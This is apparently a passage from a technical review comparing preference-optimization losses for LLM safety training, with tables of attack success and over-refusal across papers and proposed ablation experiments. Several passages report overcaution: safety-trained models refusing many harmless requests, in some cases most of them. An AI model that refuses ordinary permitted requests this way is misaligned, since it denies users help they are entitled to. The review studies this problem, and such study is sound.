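FocalPO's weight curve is bell-shaped and peaks at a margin of about −2.3, so a pair the model ranks moderately wrong still gets more weight than one it ranks correctly. The method mainly reduces the weight DPO gives to very hard pairs and does almost nothing to delay saturation.

On AlpacaEval 2, FocalPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. The loss favouring incorrectly ranked pairs did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that training should focus on correctly ranked pairs. But the two losses change the weighting by very different amounts. The loss favouring incorrectly ranked pairs also removes nearly all the weight from easy pairs, so it could have failed because easy pairs saturated too soon.

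Hard pairs may still be useful with a different loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* defines difficulty by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. Because DPO does worse on narrow-gap pairs, the method uses DPO only for wide-gap pairs and cross-entropy on the chosen response for narrow-gap ones. This worked better than discarding the narrow-gap pairs. A developer could treat a pair of refusals this way, teaching the better refusal without pushing down the other. The same treatment would be harmful for a pair of compliant answers. The method was tested on chat quality, so its value for refusal is unknown.

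*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) argues for selecting hard examples in safety training. It studies reasoning models whose internal activity indicates refusal during the reasoning, but much less so by the final output. Its method selects the examples with the largest drop, where the model seems to recognise the harm but fails to act on it. Gao and colleagues' hard pairs may instead require distinctions that the model cannot make, so the evidence for dropping those pairs does not necessarily apply to the examples selected here.

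### Choosing pairs with different update directions

Scoring pairs one at a time can select many that teach the same thing. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, therefore look for variety. They represent each pair by

z = h₊ − h₋

where h₊ and h₋ are again the average hidden vectors of the two responses. They use z as a stand-in for the update direction and ignore DPO's weight because it changes only the size of a pair's update. Their method favours pairs with large differences, but penalises a pair that resembles those already selected.

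DOG-DPO is closely related to CHES filtering. Apart from a shift of one token position, the normalized CHES score equals −h₊ · z, so a low score also requires a substantial difference between the responses. However, CHES filtering would accept a thousand clear pairs that differ in the same way, while DOG-DPO is designed to avoid such repetition.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets and selected 30,000. The table gives average attack success across four benchmarks.

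| Pairs used for DPO | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| 30,000 at random | 30.8% | 18.9% |
| 30,000 easiest, by Gao and colleagues' method | 21.1% | 8.4% |
| 30,000 with large differences | 23.1% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 with large and varied differences | 22.8% | 3.4% |
| All 259,000 | 25.6% | 2.3% |

Selecting pairs with large differences worked much better than selecting at random, which supports the case for clear pairs. Variety added little at this size but helped more with only 10,000 pairs, where it cut Llama's attack success rate from 9.2% to 4.4%.

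A separate test suggests that clear pairs can also be too repetitive. When Zhang and colleagues made their selection rule ignore variety, attack success rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on one benchmark and from 2.9% to 21.4% on another. They attribute this to selecting uniformly easy pairs. But the version in the table that selected for large differences without the variety term did nearly as well as the full method, so the result depends on how the method measures and combines those differences.

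The experiments also show a drawback of training on easy pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues' method reduced attack success to zero on three benchmarks, but the model apparently learned to refuse too broadly, refusing 39% of the harmless prompts in one of them.

DPO's weights may still affect how well a selection of pairs works. If many pairs teach the same distinction, training on some will widen the margins of the others, and their weights may all shrink toward zero together. A varied selection might keep more pairs contributing to the gradient for longer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

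### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary refusal, source and label separately. Researchers could start with a model that complies with about half of harmful requests and sample several responses to each prompt. A second model would rewrite some of them in its own style without changing whether they refuse. This would give four datasets with the same prompts and number of pairs:

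| Dataset | Responses in each pair | Who wrote the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | One refusal, one harmful answer | The model in training wrote both |
| Mixed | One refusal, one harmful answer | The second model rewrote one at random |
| Predictable | One refusal, one harmful answer | The second model always rewrote the refusal |
| Close | Two refusals or two harmful answers | The model in training wrote both |

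All four should include the same extra pairs for harmless requests, and the researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each. They should also check every label, match response lengths as closely as possible, and measure refusals of new harmful requests, resistance to attacks, and over-refusal.

If pairs need to differ in refusal without a predictable difference in source, the matched and mixed datasets should produce safer models than the other two. If the model learns best from its own wording, matched pairs should also beat mixed ones. If the predictable dataset does as well as the matched one, wrong or unchecked labels are the more likely cause of Wang and colleagues' poor results.

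If the predictable dataset does worse, another run could test whether saturation is responsible. The researchers would train on the same dataset again, rescaling the weights at each step so that their average equals that of the matched run. Safety should recover if the pairs had lost their weight too soon. If the model had learned to imitate the second model's style instead of to refuse, restoring the weights would mostly strengthen the imitation.

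## How the modified losses compare on safety tests

The choice of preference pairs can change how safe a model becomes even when the loss stays the same, so researchers testing the effect of the loss have to change only the loss and keep the pairs and the starting model fixed. The broadest comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method. The developers of a new method have more reason to tune it than its rivals, but the results these papers report for older losses are less open to that bias.

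### Nine older losses on the same 700 pairs

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF into six other languages. They trained three chat models on the resulting 700 pairs with SFT, eight existing preference losses and their own loss. GPT-4o judged the answers to harmful requests. Only a meaningful refusal counted as a failed attack, so an unrelated answer counted as a successful one.

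One of the losses, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a preference term to SFT and uses no reference model:

ORPO loss = −log P(chosen) − λ log σ(o), where o = log [odds(chosen) ÷ odds(rejected)]

Here P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and the odds are P/(1 − P). For the PIN pair, the factor σ(−o) in the gradient starts at 0.39 and falls only to 0.33 after the scam message has lost 40 nats. DPO's weight at β = 0.1 would be 0.018 by then.

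Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) adds a multiple of the length difference (chosen minus rejected) to DPO's margin. When a short refusal is preferred to a long harmful answer, the pair therefore has a lower margin and keeps its weight for longer.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. MultiJail contains harmful requests in several languages, and the mixed-language test combines languages within one request.

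| Training | Effect on the weights | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Gemma-2-9B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.9 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| SFT | Trains on the safe response only | 22.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| DPO | Shrinks as the margin grows | 14.7 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| IPO | Reaches zero at a target, then reverses | 19.1 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
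| rDPO | DPO's curve, shifted up | 33.3 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| R-DPO | Higher if the safe response is shorter | 26.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| SimPO | Uses averages per token and a target margin | 23.0 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| KTO | Bell-shaped, separate for each response | 18.6 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| CPO | DPO's curve without a reference model, plus SFT | 44.2 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| ORPO | Shrinks slowly, plus SFT | 11.5 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
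| MPO | Reaches zero at the English pair's gap | 6.0 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Three of these losses (rDPO, R-DPO and SimPO) postpone saturation on pairs with a short refusal and a long harmful answer. With both models, all three did worse than DPO on these two tests and on a third, AdvBench-X. This counts against the simplest version of the saturation argument, that keeping a pair's weight high for longer is enough to make a model safer.

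The results have other possible explanations. One is tuning, because each loss needs its own β and learning rate, and SimPO's recommended β is about 20 times DPO's usual one. Another is the scoring rule, which counts unrelated answers as successful attacks. rDPO never stops lowering the probability of the unsafe response, and this could have damaged the model's language enough to produce such answers.

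The ranking also depends on the model and the attack. On Gemma, which was fairly safe to begin with, the nine older losses differed by just over three percentage points on MultiJail, and none lowered attack success on mixed-language requests. CPO made Llama much less safe on MultiJail but cut attack success on AdvBench-X from 20.9% to 9.3%. For English requests alone, KTO had the lowest attack success of the older losses on Llama, at 4.8% compared with 9.5% for ORPO, whose lead on MultiJail came from other languages.

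ORPO was the only older loss to beat DPO on both MultiJail and AdvBench-X in both models. It includes an SFT term, but so does CPO, and SFT alone did worse than DPO on Llama. The SFT term therefore can't fully explain ORPO's advantage, although it may work better with some preference terms than others.

KTO may also have a saturation problem. *Safe at the Margins (2025)*, a study of safety training in Singlish, reports unstable rewards and gradients under KTO. Its authors suspect that KTO's reference point, z, makes the loss saturate improperly, and propose a corrected version.

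### W-DOOR and BFPO against DPO

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with W-DOOR, which weights refusal tokens separately, and with BFPO. BFPO uses a squared error, as IPO does, but sets each pair's target according to which responses are safe. The paper's own method, NSPO, uses reinforcement learning rather than a preference loss. It strips each update of the directions that would disturb how the model handles general tasks.

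The table shows attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests and accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The DPO models were trained on pairs labelled for safety.

| Model | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | ALERT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 34.2% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| | DPO | 14.8% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 62.6% |
| | W-DOOR | 30.5% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
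| | BFPO | 29.7% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 78.3% |
| | NSPO | 16.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 41.9% | 13.8% | 8.6% | 81.7% |
| | DPO | 40.9% | 18.3% | 9.6% | 80.7% |
| | W-DOOR | 15.0% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 57.9% |
| | BFPO | 34.3% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 83.9% |
| | NSPO | 19.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 82.0% |

On Qwen, W-DOOR was much safer than DPO. On Llama, DPO did much better on SORRY-Bench, while W-DOOR did better on HarmBench and ALERT. SORRY-Bench uses its own trained classifier, while GPT-4 judged the other two, so either the requests or the judge could explain why the ranking on Llama changed between benchmarks.

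Whichever of DPO and W-DOOR did better on SORRY-Bench also lost more accuracy on GSM8K. In Qwen, W-DOOR cut accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 74.8% to 37.2%. The two losses may therefore differ partly in how far they moved each model from its starting point. However, the MATH results in Llama do not fit this pattern, because W-DOOR did slightly worse than DPO there.

These results are also weak evidence about saturation. Niu and colleagues list β = 0.001 for DPO, a hundredth of the usual value. With β this small, the weight is still 0.45 when the gap between the two responses is 200 nats. It falls to 0.018 only at a gap of 4,000 nats, which is nearly 8 nats per token for a response at the 512-token limit. This version of DPO hardly saturates, so its failure to make Qwen safer must have another cause.

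W-DOOR used its developers' settings. BFPO trained on general data as well as safety data, which may explain why it kept its maths ability. NSPO trained only on safety data but also kept its maths ability, by changing the direction of its updates.

Changing the labels affected Llama more than changing the loss did. When the same team trained it with DPO on helpfulness labels instead of safety labels, attack success on SORRY-Bench rose to 89.1%.

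### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. *C-ΔΘ (2026)* includes a baseline trained with cross-entropy on refusals alone, with no harmless examples from which to learn when not to refuse. Across 30 combinations of model and type of harm, this baseline refused 93–100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones.

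DPO can have the same effect. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs (2025)*, DPO after SFT raised the share of safe responses on one set of user requests from 86.0% to 94.2%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model accepted 80.7%, down from 91.8%. With preference pairs selected differently, safety reached 100%, but XSTest acceptance fell to as low as 51.8%.

Greater safety does not always increase over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on different selections of preference pairs, attack success varied widely, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 11.9% and 16.3%, close to the original model's 12.8%.

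Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three base models to compare ORPO with ordinary SFT and with SFT on reasoning that explains why a request is safe or harmful. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
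| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
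| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO was safer than SFT on both tests in all three models. It also refused clearly fewer harmless requests in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma the difference was within the margin of error. Reasoning made much less difference than ORPO on WildJailbreak, but it nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma. On StrongREJECT, it was almost as safe as ORPO in Qwen.

Differences in the training data weaken this as evidence for ORPO's loss. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe the data as matched, but ORPO requires rejected responses, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They trained the SFT models on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO's training data therefore probably contained a larger share of safety examples, as well as harmful answers to avoid.

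The scoring could also make a damaged model look better than it is. A safety classifier would usually rate a garbled answer harmless, and the over-refusal test only looks for refusal phrases. Llama's general ability was poor after ORPO. It answered 28.5% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 35.5% after SFT and 25% expected from guessing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues' scoring would count garbled answers as successful attacks, so the same damage could make a loss look safe in one study and unsafe in the other.

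ORPO's advantage may also be limited to certain attacks. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite two earlier studies, one of them on safety, in which models trained with ORPO generalised poorly.

### Do different losses build refusal differently?

The same team computed a refusal direction for each layer of the trained models by subtracting the average internal activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the data therefore changed the refusal direction more than adding a preference term to the loss did. The similarity between SFT and ORPO is unsurprising, since ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss.

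They then used activation patching, which replaces one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measures the effect on refusal. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, which reduced refusal with an effect of −0.33. The effect weakened to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO, where several other components also contributed to refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suggest that this shift may explain the fall in attack success.

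Gemma's results count against that explanation. Refusal was spread fairly evenly across components after both SFT and ORPO, yet attack success on StrongREJECT was 31.0% after SFT and zero after ORPO. The researchers link the even spread to Gemma's high over-refusal under both methods. But in Llama, SFT with reasoning concentrated refusal in one component and still produced 42.8% over-refusal. Training methods can distribute refusal differently across components, but in these measurements the differences do not reliably predict how the model will behave.

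The ORPO results cannot show what the gradient weights contributed, because ORPO changed the data, the loss and the use of rejected responses together. Comparing models trained with DPO and IPO on the same pairs would be more informative, since the two losses use the same margin and differ only in how they weight the gradient at each margin.

### Does a gain survive a second judge?

Nguyen and colleagues, who developed BSO, repeated their evaluation of Llama-3.2-3B with DeepSeek-V4 in place of the automated reward and cost models. DeepSeek-V4 scored every answer for helpfulness and safety, and BSO again came first on both measures, ahead of SafeDPO. This makes it less likely that BSO's lead came only from a quirk of the reward and cost models. However, both evaluations used ordinary test prompts, not adversarial attacks.

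SafeDPO has also done worse than other new methods. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) report clearly better results with a method that first trains one model for helpfulness and then uses it to guide safety training. That method changes much more than the weighting, so its better results do not show that SafeDPO's offset is the wrong size.

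### An ablation that would isolate the weighting

Most of the apparent gains from new losses have several possible causes. ORPO, CPO and W-DOOR combine new gradient weights with direct training on refusals. BFPO and SFT with reasoning also add data. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite evidence that the balance between safety and usefulness changes with model size.

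Four training runs on the same clear refusal pairs could separate the weighting from the SFT term:

| | Without an SFT term | With an SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | DPO | DPO plus SFT |
| Weights that saturate later | DPO with an offset | DPO with an offset plus SFT |

All four runs should use the same reference model and β. An offset of 4 nearly doubles a pair's starting weight, so the researchers should rescale that part of the loss to give every run the same starting weight. They should also repeat each run with several random seeds and add the same harmless examples to all four.

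Comparing the models after the same number of steps could still favor whichever loss had changed the model most. It would be fairer to compare checkpoints at which each model refuses the same share of harmless requests, such as 10%. If the offset lowers attack success at those checkpoints, having the gradient saturate later helps. If only the SFT term lowers it, the model needed more direct training on refusals.

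Two existing ablations come close to this. In one, Nguyen and colleagues varied the steepness of BSO's weights while keeping the pairs and the safety penalty fixed. But their penalty gives safe-versus-unsafe pairs a very large starting weight even at λ = 0, so the test compares extreme weightings with more extreme ones.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the weights matter. For each translated pair, MPO pushes the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities towards the original model's gap on the English version of that pair. Pairs further from their target get larger weights. When the researchers replaced these targets with a single constant, higher values made the model safer but badly damaged its general ability. A constant of 1.58, the average of the English gaps, brought only limited safety gains.

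Both versions used the same pairs and average target, so the advantage of separate targets must come from how they distribute weight across pairs, including which pairs get negative weight. A pair's weight turns negative once the pair passes its target.
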